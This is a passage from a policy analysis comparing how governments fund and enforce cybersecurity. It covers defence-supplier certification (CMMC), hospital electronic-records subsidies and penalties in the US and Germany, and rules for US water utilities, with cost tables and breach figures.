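
A firm without a defence contract cannot pass on the cost of an assessment. If a newcomer spends $102,000 on an assessment and has a one-in-five chance of winning the contract it wants, that contract would have to bring in $510,000 above its other costs for the bid to break even on average. A rival that already has a certificate, paid for partly by its current defence contracts, can bid lower. The Pentagon also declined to promise to reimburse reassessments, so even established suppliers are unsure what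 they can recover.

### The dispute over who should pay, and who has left

Kelly Loeffler, who heads the SBA, called CMMC an "untenable barrier" that was pushing small firms out of defence work. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) quotes similar warnings from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's technology chief. In her suspension memo, Davies called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly, according to *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026).

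This reversed the Pentagon's earlier position that suppliers were already required to have the controls in place. Under the earlier position, a firm facing a $594,000 bill should have spent most of that money years ago, and may have underbid firms that complied. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon technology chief, argued against loosening the standard.

Suppliers' complaints partly support that view. Davies said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) that the review drew over 1,100 responses and more than half favoured the pause. But Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, which Hive Systems described from press reports, often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion about which information needs protection. The assessor's fee was only one of several complaints. A firm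 would face most of these costs under honest self-assessment too.

Some small suppliers may be unable to afford the security controls, even though they were already required to have them. The Pentagon tolerated widespread non-compliance for years, so many small firms set their prices without including the cost of security. Suddenly enforcing the rule could drive some of them out of defence work.

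There is little evidence that firms have left defence work. The SBA said many had left or considered leaving, but it gave no number and grouped the two together. In an October survey by the assessment firm Redspin, covered in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, most respondents were still working towards Level 2 or already had it, and spending was largely unchanged. Firms that have quit defence work are unlikely to answer such a survey, so it cannot show how many have left. A better test would compare how many small firms bid for contracts that involve controlled information with how many bid for other defence contracts, before and after November 2025.

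The Pentagon could also learn far more from completed assessments. Assessors upload their results to a department system, and many of the same suppliers had earlier reported their own compliance. Comparing the assessments with those reports would show how much suppliers overrate themselves and on which controls. The roughly 2,000 certified firms are probably better prepared than the rest, so other suppliers likely overrate themselves more.

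The Pentagon has some data for testing whether certified firms suffer fewer break-ins, because contracts already require suppliers to report certain cyber incidents. The comparison would have to allow for certified firms noticing more of their break-ins.

### Free advice, but little money

The Pentagon offers free help. Project Spectrum, which provides training and advisers to help with paperwork, had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, equal to about one in seven small suppliers. The National Security Agency offers threat information and checks for weak points, but these services cover only some of the requirements and had only about 1,600 participants. A mentoring programme paired 65 small firms with experienced contractors. None of these programmes pays for the new systems and subscriptions that make up most of the cost.

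Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon let firms use state grants for CMMC costs, so a firm's location affects how much help it gets to meet a federal condition. McVay (2025) wrote that Congress was considering including mentoring, grace periods and clearer cost-recovery rules in its 2026 defence bill.

CSIS suggested ten-year federal loans, with repayments built into contract prices or forgiven for good performance. A loan would solve the cash problem for a sound firm, but a newcomer that failed to win a contract would still owe the money. The Cyber AB mentioned tax credits or grants, though a tax credit could have the same drawbacks as Maryland's.

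The Cyber AB's other idea looks more promising for the smallest suppliers. The government or a large contractor would run a secure system on which small firms could view and work on controlled information without storing it on their own computers. Less of each firm would then have to meet the 110 requirements, much as Tennessee's shared purchasing spares a town from running its own monitoring. But the shared system would not protect a factory's machines from ransomware, and a break-in to that system could expose many suppliers' work at once.

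Universities that do defence research wanted more flexible rules and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026).

### Checking fewer firms, more often

Outside checks seem necessary, given what the inspector general found, but the Pentagon may not need to check every firm. Random checks with heavy penalties could deter much of the lying. If a firm saves $389,000 by falsely reporting that it has the controls, and expects to lose $4.6 million if caught, the amount MORSE Corp lost, it would gain by lying only if its chance of being caught were below about 8.5%. Checking that share of the 76,600 firms over three years would take around 2,200 assessments a year. Private assessors certified nearly that many firms between early 2025 and August 2026.

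The calculation is optimistic. With Georgia Tech's smaller settlement, the chance would have to exceed 44%. A small firm that cannot pay $4.6 million can lose only what it owns, and a penalty will not help a firm that misunderstands the requirements. Random checks would therefore work best alongside free advice, with full assessments reserved for suppliers whose information would do the most damage if stolen.

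A check every three years is also poorly suited to defending against AI-enabled attacks. Davies said that compliance is only a "point-in-time check" and that CMMC ignored the machinery on suppliers' production lines. The present rules can discourage improvement, because a certified firm must pay for another complete assessment if it makes a significant change to its network. The Cyber AB proposed letting assessors examine only what had changed and rewarding firms that monitor their systems continuously. It rated multi-factor authentication, limits on access, monitoring and prompt patching as the most useful of the 110 requirements, and documentation as the least useful. A first stage limited to those baseline controls would cost small firms less and deal with the most common attacks.

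The suspension may make any future condition harder to enforce, because suppliers may reasonably doubt the next deadline. About 2,000 suppliers paid for certificates, expecting an advantage from November 2026, while those that waited avoided the expense and can still bid. The Cyber AB has asked the Pentagon to keep existing certificates valid whatever replaces Phase II.

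## Hospitals: payments first, penalties later

Under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009 (HITECH), the US government first paid hospitals to replace paper charts with electronic health records, then cut payments to hospitals that had not done so. The Pentagon later gave its suppliers a deadline and very little money, then withdrew the deadline. An electronic record is not a security measure, but HITECH is a well-studied case of a subsidy followed by a penalty, because researchers could compare the hospitals it covered with others that it left out.

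### The payments and the tests

The money came through two public insurance programmes: Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Medicare started with $2 million for each hospital, added $200 for each patient discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th in a year, and multiplied the total by roughly the share of the hospital's care that Medicare paid for. The hospital received that amount in its first year, three-quarters of it in the second, half in the third and a quarter in the fourth.

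Hospitals that joined late received less. The table shows the totals for a hospital with 5,000 discharges a year and a 45% Medicare share, whose full first payment would be about $1.25 million.

| First year of payment | Number of payments | Total from Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, 2012 or 2013 | 4 | $3.1 million |
| 2014 | 3 | $1.9 million |
| 2015 | 2 | $0.9 million |
| 2016 or later | 0 | $0 |

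Medicare normally raises its hospital rates each year to keep up with costs. The penalties began in 2015, when a hospital that failed the tests lost a quarter of that rise. The loss grew to half in 2016 and three-quarters from 2017. With a 3% yearly rise, a hospital that earns $25 million from Medicare inpatients would lose about $188,000 in the first year, $375,000 in the second and $563,000 in each later year.

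To earn the money, a hospital had to install government-certified software and show "meaningful use" of it. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes three stages, each more demanding than the last. In the first, doctors had to meet 15 core objectives, and hospitals had a similar list. One objective was to enter at least one drug order by computer for more than 30% of patients on medication. The second stage required computer entry for more than 60% of all medication orders. Another objective was to review the security risks to patient data, which was about the closest the requirements came to cybersecurity.

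Hospitals and doctors reported their own results, and the government audited only some of them. In 2017 the health department's inspector general estimated that Medicare had paid about $729 million to doctors and other clinicians who had not met the conditions. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* notes that some critics called the scheme a "check the box" exercise, because it measured whether staff followed required steps, not whether care improved.

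### How much adoption the money caused

About 98% of eligible hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion, while 60% of eligible office-based practitioners took part and received $16.2 billion. Because so few eligible hospitals stayed out, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used hospitals that the law excluded as their comparison group. These were mostly specialised institutions, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* gives the sample as 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals, followed from 2008 to 2015. The adoption figures below come from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

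| Yearly growth in the share of hospitals with electronic records | Before the payments | After they began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Adoption sped up in both groups, perhaps because software improved or hospitals saw others using it. Adler-Milstein and Jha could therefore credit HITECH only with the difference between the two groups' increases, about 8 points a year. By this reasoning, adoption among eligible hospitals would have grown by 6.4 points a year without the law instead of 14.2, so about 45% of the growth would have happened anyway.

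The method removes any constant difference between the groups, but it assumes that adoption would have sped up by the same amount in both without the law, which is doubtful. A general hospital gains more from a shared record than a psychiatric hospital does, because it passes each patient between many departments. General hospitals were also already adopting faster before 2011, and new technology often spreads faster once a fair number of buyers have it. If their adoption was about to speed up anyway, the comparison overstates HITECH's effect. The law could also have slowed adoption in the other group by keeping software companies busy with customers who had a deadline.

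Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2015), in *Investment subsidies and the adoption of electronic medical records in hospitals*, found a smaller effect. Adoption at the independent hospitals they studied rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. They estimated that without the subsidy it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013, which implies that the subsidy accounted for about a third of the rise between 2008 and 2011. They put the cost of each additional adoption at $48 million.

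The two studies defined an electronic record differently. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* used a strict definition and reports that the share of hospitals with one rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015. Dranove and colleagues' starting point of 48% evidently came from a looser definition. Their study also covered only the years up to 2011, the first year of payments.

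Adler-Milstein and Jha's figures imply a lower cost. An extra increase of about 8 percentage points a year for five years comes to about 39 points, or some 1,660 hospitals. The government paid hospitals $21 billion over the period, or about $12.6 million for each additional adoption. Even this lower estimate is about two and a half times the average payment of about $4.9 million per eligible hospital, because much of the money went to hospitals that already had electronic records in 2010 or would soon have bought them.

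Neither study can separate the effect of the payments from that of the threatened penalty, because eligible hospitals expected both and ineligible hospitals expected neither. Nearly all the growth came before the first penalty in 2015, so if the penalty contributed to that growth, it did so because hospitals anticipated it. Children's hospitals would make a useful test, because they could collect Medicaid payments but were not paid under the Medicare rates that the penalty reduced.

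### Small and rural hospitals

The formula should have helped smaller hospitals, since it was far more generous to small institutions than the school cybersecurity pilot's flat sum per student. A hospital with 1,000 discharges started from the same $2 million as one with 1,149, and the largest possible starting amount was only about $6.4 million. Even so, AJMC's *EHR Adoption in US Hospitals Progresses but Challenges Persist* reports that small and rural hospitals were still behind as the penalties began.

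Medicare paid a hospital only after it had bought the system, trained its staff and passed the tests, so hospitals without savings had to borrow first. Medicaid, by contrast, would pay in the first year for adopting the software alone. A shortage of staff was another constraint, and the government set up regional centres to advise small practices and rural hospitals, an in-kind subsidy on top of the cash.

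The gap narrowed but did not close. According to *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, more than 90% of general hospitals adopted a record system within a decade, but smaller and rural hospitals still trailed in using the more advanced functions, and researchers pointed to their limited capital. A hospital could therefore avoid the penalty with barely enough staff to run its system. The same would probably happen with security monitoring.

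### What the new systems exposed

Paper charts were hard to steal in bulk because a thief had to enter the building and could carry only so many. A thief can copy electronic records using one employee's stolen password, and ransomware can lock them, forcing a whole hospital back to paper at once. Hospitals also connected their records to insurers, laboratories and billing companies, each of which gave attackers another way in.

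The worst example so far is the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) calls it the largest breach of protected health data in American history. The attackers entered through a remote-access service that lacked multi-factor authentication, and for weeks afterwards hospitals across the country had trouble getting paid. The spillover was direct, since even hospitals with excellent security lost income when a supplier skipped a basic control.

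It is hard to say how much HITECH contributed to the rise in attacks. The same law introduced the duty to report large breaches of health data, so no comparable earlier count exists. Reports of breaches affecting 500 or more people about doubled between 2018 and 2023, but criminals also turned to ransomware in those years and would have attacked hospitals' other computers even if charts had stayed on paper.

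Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items*, a law firm's summary of a 2026 report by IBM, puts the average cost of a health-care breach at $6.64 million, the highest of any industry. AI-driven attacks were up 56% on the previous year's study and added an average of $1 million to the cost of a breach. IBM sells security services. All 602 organisations it studied had already suffered a breach, so the figures are a better guide to the cost of a breach than to the likelihood of an attack.

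### Germany's fund and its softened penalty

Germany followed HITECH's order of payments before penalties but, unlike HITECH, set aside a share of each grant for security. The Hospital Future Act of 2020 created a fund of up to €4.3 billion for hospitals. The federal government offered €3 billion, and the states or the hospitals' owners could add up to €1.3 billion, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Kliniken* (2026).

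At least 15% of the money for each project had to go to information security. If hospitals drew the full €4.3 billion, at least €645 million would go to security, an average of about €350,000 for each of the country's 1,841 hospitals. A rule like this encourages hospitals to relabel other spending as security, because any modern patient portal includes a login system that they could count. The federal office in charge, the Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung, anticipated this problem and advised hospitals in its *Empfehlung zur Umsetzung von IT-Sicherheitsmaßnahmen im Rahmen von Fördervorhaben aus dem Krankenhauszukunftsfonds* to do more than buy digital services with security components built in.

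The Digital Radar, a questionnaire sent to hospitals in three waves, scored their digital maturity from 0 to 100. The average rose from 33.3 in 2021 to 42.4 in 2024 and 55.0 in 2026. *Krankenhäuser treiben Digitalisierung voran* (2026), a statement by the German hospitals' association (DKG), adds that smaller hospitals improved too.

The final evaluation, which the research group presented on November 23, 2026, found that each €1,000 of funding per bed was associated with a score 1.2 points higher. Germany has roughly 475,000 hospital beds, so the full fund would be about €9,000 a bed. At 1.2 points per €1,000, the fund would account for about 11 of the 21.7 points gained, or half. This is close to HITECH's 55%, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The German association may partly reflect a selection effect. It is also weak evidence about security in particular, because a hospital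 can raise its score with better patient portals.

The penalty covers even fewer security measures. Under GKV-Spitzenverband and DKG's *Digitalisierungsabschlags-Vereinbarung* (2024), an agreement between the health insurers and the hospitals, a hospital can lose up to 2% of its payment for each inpatient case if it lacks certain digital services. The five services are patient portals, digital nursing and treatment notes, decision support, medication management and electronic ordering. A hospital that has all five avoids the penalty even if it has no working backups.

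The threatened penalty was also late and mild. Deductions were to run from January 2025, but the two sides settled the terms only in August 2024. For 2025 and 2026, a hospital can avoid the penalty by proving that it has ordered the services, and deductions start only once its state has approved its 2026 budget. A hospital replacing its main information system is exempt while it does so. From 2027, the agreement gradually makes the penalty depend on whether hospitals use the services instead of whether they own them.

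| Year | Maximum cut for missing services | Maximum cut for too little use | Use that avoids the second cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 2.0% | 0% | – |
| 2027 | 1.6% | 0.4% | over 60% |
| 2028 | 1.2% | 0.8% | over 70% |
| 2029 | 1.0% | 1.0% | over 80% |
| 2030 | 0.8% | 1.2% | over 80% |
| 2031 | 0.4% | 1.6% | over 80% |

In the later years, the full 2% penalty would cost the average German hospital up to €1.6 million a year, based on average annual revenue of about €81 million (about €150 billion across all hospitals). The average hospital's share of the fund was at most about €2.3 million, paid once. In June 2026 the hospitals' association argued that the penalty agreement was no longer necessary because scores had risen. Nobody has measured whether hospitals bought the services partly because the penalty was coming, but if they did, the rise in scores would be a reason to keep the agreement.

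There were good reasons for some of the delay. Hospitals everywhere were ordering similar systems at the same time, and heise online's *Digital radar* reports that a federal health official cited a shortage of skilled workers and bureaucratic hurdles. The more lasting complaint is about running costs, because the fund paid for buying systems that hospitals now have to maintain. KH-IT, an association of hospital IT managers, argued in its *Stellungnahme Sofortprogramm Cybersecurity im Gesundheitswesen* (2026) that the fund had left security needs uncovered, above all staff, operation and maintenance. Its members would benefit from more money, but the complaint matches what American state officials said about their grants.

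### New York's rules and capital money

When Governor Kathy Hochul proposed security rules for New York State's hospitals in November 2023, she also pointed to $500 million in the state budget that health facilities could apply for to upgrade their technology. The rules took effect on October 2, 2024, and gave hospitals a year to meet most of them. A hospital must appoint a chief information security officer, use multi-factor authentication, assess its risks and test its systems for weaknesses every year, train its staff and have a plan for responding to attacks.

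New York's fund is a poor match for the costs of compliance, because it pays for capital projects, while a security officer's salary and a monitoring subscription recur every year. The state estimated that a compliant programme would cost from about $50,000 a year at the smallest hospitals to about $2 million at the largest. The fund was also open to projects such as new record systems, and it is unclear how much went to security, which hospitals won awards or how many met the October 2025 deadline.

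New York's duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours applied from the first day, a year before the other requirements, which makes the effect of those requirements easier to measure. The state should have a year of incident reports from before the deadline to compare with later ones. The early counts are probably too low because hospitals were still learning to report, but few security programmes have any baseline at all.

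### The federal rule that keeps slipping

Every American hospital must already protect electronic health data under the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule dates from 2003 and lets an organisation skip some protections, including encryption, if it documents why they are unreasonable in its case.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a much stricter version in the last weeks of the Biden administration. It would end most of that discretion and require encryption, multi-factor authentication, an inventory of equipment, scans for weaknesses every six months and a yearly penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Hospitals would also need a plan to restore critical systems within 72 hours. The proposal was a response to the rise in large breaches, according to *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected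 for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026).

HHS estimated that its proposed update to the HIPAA Security Rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, according to Coalfire's *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027*. Hospitals, clinics, insurers and their suppliers would share the five-year total of about $33 billion. HITECH paid hospitals and practitioners $38 billion to adopt electronic records, but the proposal offered no money to secure them. It also allowed about eight months from publication to compliance, while HITECH gave hospitals nearly six years before the first penalty.

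HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, many from hospitals and doctors' groups that objected to the cost, the disruption and the timetable. In December 2025 a coalition of more than 100 health organisations, led by CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives, urged the department to withdraw the proposal. The cost objection is strongest for small hospitals, because a hospital with 25 beds would have to pay for a penetration test just as one with 500 would. It is weaker for the largest systems, many of which already do most of what the proposal requires. Some of the $33 billion would also pay for protections that the present rule already expects unless a hospital has a documented reason for not having them. The Pentagon similarly argued that its 110 requirements were already in force when it defended leaving their cost out of its own estimate.

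The companies that make record systems had a narrower complaint. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) objected that the proposal told hospitals to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" on passwords without naming any. It called for HHS to publish a new proposal that named the department's own health-care security guidance as the source. Naming a source would help small hospitals that cannot afford a lawyer to interpret the rule. But HHS would also need staff to keep the guidance current. It last updated the main publications in 2023, before AI tools began finding, within weeks, flaws that had puzzled maintainers for years.

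The timetable has slipped repeatedly. In August 2025 HHS planned to finish the security rule by May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Cyber Health Data Rule Update Targeted for Finish in 2026*, 2025). It has since moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). These dates are not binding. In November 2026 the department finished a separate update to HIPAA's privacy rule almost six years after proposing it (Alder, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, 2026). If the security rule takes as long, it will arrive in late 2030.

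HHS had a plan much closer to HITECH's. In 2024 it asked Congress for $800 million to help about 2,000 high-need hospitals install basic protections in 2027 and 2028, roughly $400,000 each, and another $500 million to encourage all hospitals to go further. Starting in 2029, Medicare would have cut payments to hospitals without the basic protections. Congress did not take up the plan, and HHS went ahead with an unfunded requirement, much as federal regulators did with water utilities.

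### Does the order matter?

The case for paying first is that a grant and a later penalty can together persuade a hospital to make an upgrade that the grant alone would not. Suppose a security upgrade costs a hospital $1 million over five years and would save it $500,000 in expected losses, with most of the remaining benefit going to patients and other organisations. The government offers $300,000. On money alone, the hospital declines because it would spend $1 million to gain $800,000. The government then adds a penalty of $100,000 a year for the last three years if the hospital doesn't upgrade. A hospital that is certain of the penalty would gain $1.1 million by upgrading, so it goes ahead.

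A hospital that doubts the government will impose the penalty may not upgrade. It will do so only if it puts the chance of the penalty at two-thirds or more. At even odds, it expects to gain $950,000, which is less than the upgrade costs. A grant of $500,000 would persuade it, but hospitals that would have upgraded anyway would collect the larger grant too. Across 100 hospitals, a penalty they believed in would save the government $20 million compared with the larger grants.

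HITECH's penalty was credible because Congress had written the dates and the size of the cuts into law in 2009. Medicare could apply the cuts automatically by paying less, without inspecting anyone or going to court, and few general hospitals can do without Medicare's business. By contrast, the German penalty depended on terms that hospitals helped to negotiate, and the date for the American security rule appears only in a department's agenda.

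Paying first probably also made it possible to enforce the penalty. By 2015 most eligible hospitals had electronic records, so Medicare cut payments only to the minority that had turned down help. The Pentagon's deadline, by contrast, would have shut nearly all the affected suppliers out of new work. A government that threatens almost a whole industry will usually back down, and firms can predict that.

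HITECH also pushed hospitals to act early by reducing payments to those that started late. A hospital that waited therefore lost money even if Congress cancelled the later penalties, as some managers may have expected. The rising match in the state and local grants also favoured an early start, but it discouraged the poorest applicants, who needed the most time to find their share. A government could offer small hospitals the full amount for longer and reduce it early for large ones.

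Partial grants followed by penalties do not work for a hospital that cannot raise the rest of the money. A hospital with $200,000 of its own and a $300,000 grant cannot buy a $1 million upgrade, and the penalty then takes another $100,000 a year from its budget. HITECH allowed hardship exemptions, for example for hospitals with poor broadband. An exemption spares the hospital's finances but leaves its patients' data as exposed as before. For the smallest hospitals, a full grant paid up front or a cybersecurity service bought by the state therefore makes more sense than a penalty.

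Timing is the harder problem in applying this design to security. A record system that a hospital installed in 2013 was still useful in 2015, when hospitals were tested, but a firewall that met the standard in the first year of a grant may be of little use by the time a penalty starts six years later. The government could bring penalties forward for the few controls that any hospital can adopt quickly, starting with multi-factor authentication and tested backups, and keep the longer schedule for costly work such as replacing old equipment. It could also follow Germany's shift from checking whether hospitals own systems to checking whether they use them, and cut payments according to how many staff logins use a second proof of identity or how long critical patches take to install.

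## US water utilities: a mandate without money

In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates American drinking water, told the states to start checking the cybersecurity of their water systems. EPA gave them advice but little money for the work. States and water associations challenged the order in court, and EPA withdrew it seven months after issuing it.

The United States has about 150,000 drinking water and sewage utilities, most of them small (Willson, 2026, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). Customers pay for them mainly through local water bills, which councils are reluctant to raise. Washington has less power over them than it had over hospitals, because they receive no federal insurance payments that it could threaten to cut. But unlike a small defence supplier's customers, a water utility's customers cannot switch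 to a competitor, so the utility can recover the whole cost of a security rule if the council agrees to charge them.

### An $8,850 fix in Michigan

In late July 2026 someone attacked the cellular modems that connect the water plant in Algonac, Michigan, to its remote equipment. The plant delivers about 1.5 million gallons a day to the city, a neighbouring township and parts of another. Topping (2026) reports in *Algonac, Michigan, water plant hit in cyberattack on cellular modems* that the city contained the attack without significant effects on operations but has not said whether operators briefly lost control.

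The modems link the plant to programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that start pumps and open valves. The city approved replacement modems that include a firewall and accept connections only from allowed addresses. The old modems presumably lacked these protections or did not use them.

The upgrade costs $8,850. Spread over a year's output, that is 1.6 cents per 1,000 gallons, or about a dollar for a household that uses 60,000 gallons a year. Public records don't show whether anyone has installed the new modems.

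Willson reports attacks on at least 30 water systems in 12 states in the summer Algonac was attacked. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a July 30 alert, describes how intruders reached controllers directly over the internet, changed the controllers' network addresses, and set passwords that locked out the operators. In some cases the intruders first had to turn on password protection, which the utility had apparently left off.

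Some utilities lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and others had flooding. The damage depended partly on whether staff could run the equipment by hand. In Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, hackers shut down the control system for the treatment plant and well. Officials asked residents to save water until the system was restored hours later. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, although Associated Press' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) quotes an official saying all nine were operating safely. Investigators have not publicly linked Algonac to this campaign.

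None of these break-ins seems to have needed AI. Michael Garcia, a former policy official at CISA, told Willson that the missing protections were basic controls known for decades. But AI makes it easier to find utilities that lack them. Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* reports a separate advisory from five federal agencies, which said that attackers were using internet scanning services and AI-assisted scripts to find and target Siemens controllers. A town of 2,000 people could once hope to be overlooked, but such scripts make that less likely.

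Small utilities also share contractors. Algonac and two other Michigan communities that suffered similar attacks all used the same company to set up their control systems, though there is no public evidence that anyone broke into the company. The FBI and EPA warned that similar setups from one supplier let attackers repeat a successful method across its customers. Sharing a contractor could also make repairs cheaper, because a state could pay that company to fix every system it had installed.

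### The 2018 law: assess and certify

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, write an emergency response plan, and certify to EPA that they have done both. They must repeat these steps every five years.

A certificate shows only that an official has told EPA the documents exist. EPA did not review their quality, and the law does not require a utility to fix the weaknesses it finds. A utility could list its exposed modems as a serious risk, certify on time, and leave them running.

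The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Met 2018 Water Security Requirements but Needs to Improve Oversight* (2022) found that 19% of the covered systems, serving 40 million people, had not submitted the required certification. It also found that EPA lacked accurate contact details for water systems and had published no guidance on enforcement.

The law leaves out most small towns, including Braham, which is well below the threshold. In Iowa, 93% of water systems serve between 25 and 3,300 people (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule*, 2023).

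### The 2023 order and the lawsuit

EPA tried to reach these smaller systems through an existing inspection. States visit each public water system every three to five years for a "sanitary survey", which checks whether it can supply safe water. In a memorandum dated March 3, 2023, EPA told states to check the computers that run water equipment during these visits or in some equivalent way. If an inspector judged a gap to be a "significant deficiency", the utility would have to correct it.

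On April 17, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked a federal appeals court to review the memorandum, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. Two industry groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), joined them.

The legal dispute was about whether EPA's order created new requirements. EPA said that existing regulations already required these checks, so it only had to explain what the rules meant. The states replied that EPA was adding requirements to the inspections by memorandum without admitting it. They also pointed out that Congress's 2018 law had limited cybersecurity requirements to larger systems (Regulatory Oversight, 2023, a law firm's blog). This looks like their strongest point, because EPA's order applied to systems of every size.

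On practical grounds, the states objected that their inspectors lacked the expertise to judge cybersecurity, which was probably true in many places, and that a visit every three to five years was too rare to keep up with new threats. Infrequent visits are a reason to add other checks, but a poor reason to have none. If the order had stood and every visit had included the new check, inspectors would have reached every system on a three-year cycle by July 2026, and about two-thirds of those on a five-year cycle. EPA's checklist covered whether utilities had changed default passwords.

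The Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies (AMWA), which represents the largest public utilities, asked how an inspector would verify a utility's cybersecurity. Its *Comments on Evaluating Cybersecurity During Public Water System Sanitary Surveys* (2023) warned that letting many state inspectors into utilities' internal networks would create a new risk. AMWA suggested that inspectors look at logbooks instead, although a logbook is only slightly better evidence than the utility's word. It also feared that state open-records laws could force inspectors to publish a utility's weaknesses. EPA had suggested that inspectors leave their findings with the utility, but a state would then struggle to prove a violation or confirm a repair.

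On cost, the associations argued that Congress wanted to help small systems, not regulate them, because new requirements would strain their budgets and staff without proportionate benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that residents would have paid "inflated water bills with no benefit", but she gave no figure for the increase in her statement. Some items on EPA's checklist, such as changing default passwords, cost almost nothing. Others, such as a monthly review of every device on the network, would take time that a utility with four or five employees may not have.

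The court suspended the order on July 12, 2023. AWWA and NRWA (2023) had asked for the pause to spare their members costly changes before a ruling. EPA rescinded the order on October 11, so the court never ruled. EPA's *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (2023) cites the litigation as the reason and encourages states to keep reviewing cybersecurity voluntarily.

### What inspectors and scans found afterwards

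EPA could still enforce the 2018 law, and in May 2024 it announced that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected were violating it. Only 19% of covered systems had failed to certify, so if the inspected systems were typical, at least half of all covered systems had certified and were still breaking the law. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different years and inspectors may have visited the utilities they were most worried about. A violation can also be as small as a missing section in a plan.

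The inspectors' other findings are more informative about security. Some utilities had never changed default passwords, some shared one login among all staff, and some had not cut off former employees' access.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Concerns Related to Drinking Water Systems* (2024) describes a scan, done without site visits, of the public-facing networks of 1,062 drinking water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. On October 8, 2024, the scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them (9%), which together serve 26.6 million people. Another 211 had less serious weaknesses, namely login pages or other entry points visible from outside.

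The 9% and the 70% measure different things, because a scan from outside cannot detect a shared login or a poor emergency plan. The scan's scoring also counted problems such as weak email security, so a critical weakness does not necessarily mean that an outsider could reach a pump. The 97 systems with serious weaknesses serve an average of about 274,000 people, compared with 182,000 for all the systems scanned. Large utilities probably have more equipment online for a scan to find.

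The scan covered no small systems, although many of the utilities attacked in 2026 were small. Extending it to small systems would answer some of the 2023 objections. An outside scan does not require a state inspector to understand control systems or enter a utility's network, and it can run every week instead of every three to five years. It could also check the most useful rule, that no controller should be reachable from the public internet.

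### New York's rules and the grants beside them

New York State proposed its own cybersecurity rules for water systems in July 2025 and has since adopted them. Its acting chief cyber officer, Michaela Lee, said the state could not wait for "stalled federal mandates", according to The Record's *New York cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027*. The rules apply to community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people and require response plans, incident reports and cybersecurity training for certified operators. Systems that serve more than 50,000 people must also put an executive in charge of security and monitor their networks.

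Sewage plants face parallel rules. New York Rural Water Association's *New Cybersecurity Requirements* gives March 11, 2027 as their deadline for security controls. By March 28, a senior official, in some towns the mayor, must certify that the controls are in place. This is still self-reporting, but it is stronger than the 2018 certificate because the official vouches for working protections, not just a document.

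New York avoided several problems that had defeated the federal order. It used its own regulations, so nobody could accuse it of exceeding EPA's authority. *New York’s New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations* (Copeland, Spencer and Ryan, 2026) explains that the state also changed its open-records regulations to protect confidential information about cybersecurity incidents.

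The proposed version also exempted systems whose control equipment has no connection to office computers or outside networks. A small utility could therefore comply cheaply by disconnecting its equipment, but someone would then have to drive to each pump to check it. Many utilities connected their equipment to avoid those trips.

The state created a $2.5 million grant programme to help with the cost. A utility can get up to $50,000 for an assessment and up to $100,000 for upgrades. If every grant were for the maximum amount, the money would cover both assessments and upgrades for 16 utilities, or assessments alone for 50.

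### What a rule adds to the water bill

New York officials estimated that the proposed rules would cost a system serving 3,300 to 50,000 people up to $150,000 a year, according to an earlier article in The Record. The table shows that amount per connection for utilities of different sizes, assuming 2.5 people per connection.

| Utility | Connections | People served | Extra per connection per year | Extra per month |
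|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 1,000 | 2,500 | $150.00 | $12.50 |
| Smallest system the rules cover | 1,320 | 3,300 | $114.00 | $9.50 |
| Top of the state's estimate | 20,000 | 50,000 | $7.50 | $0.63 |
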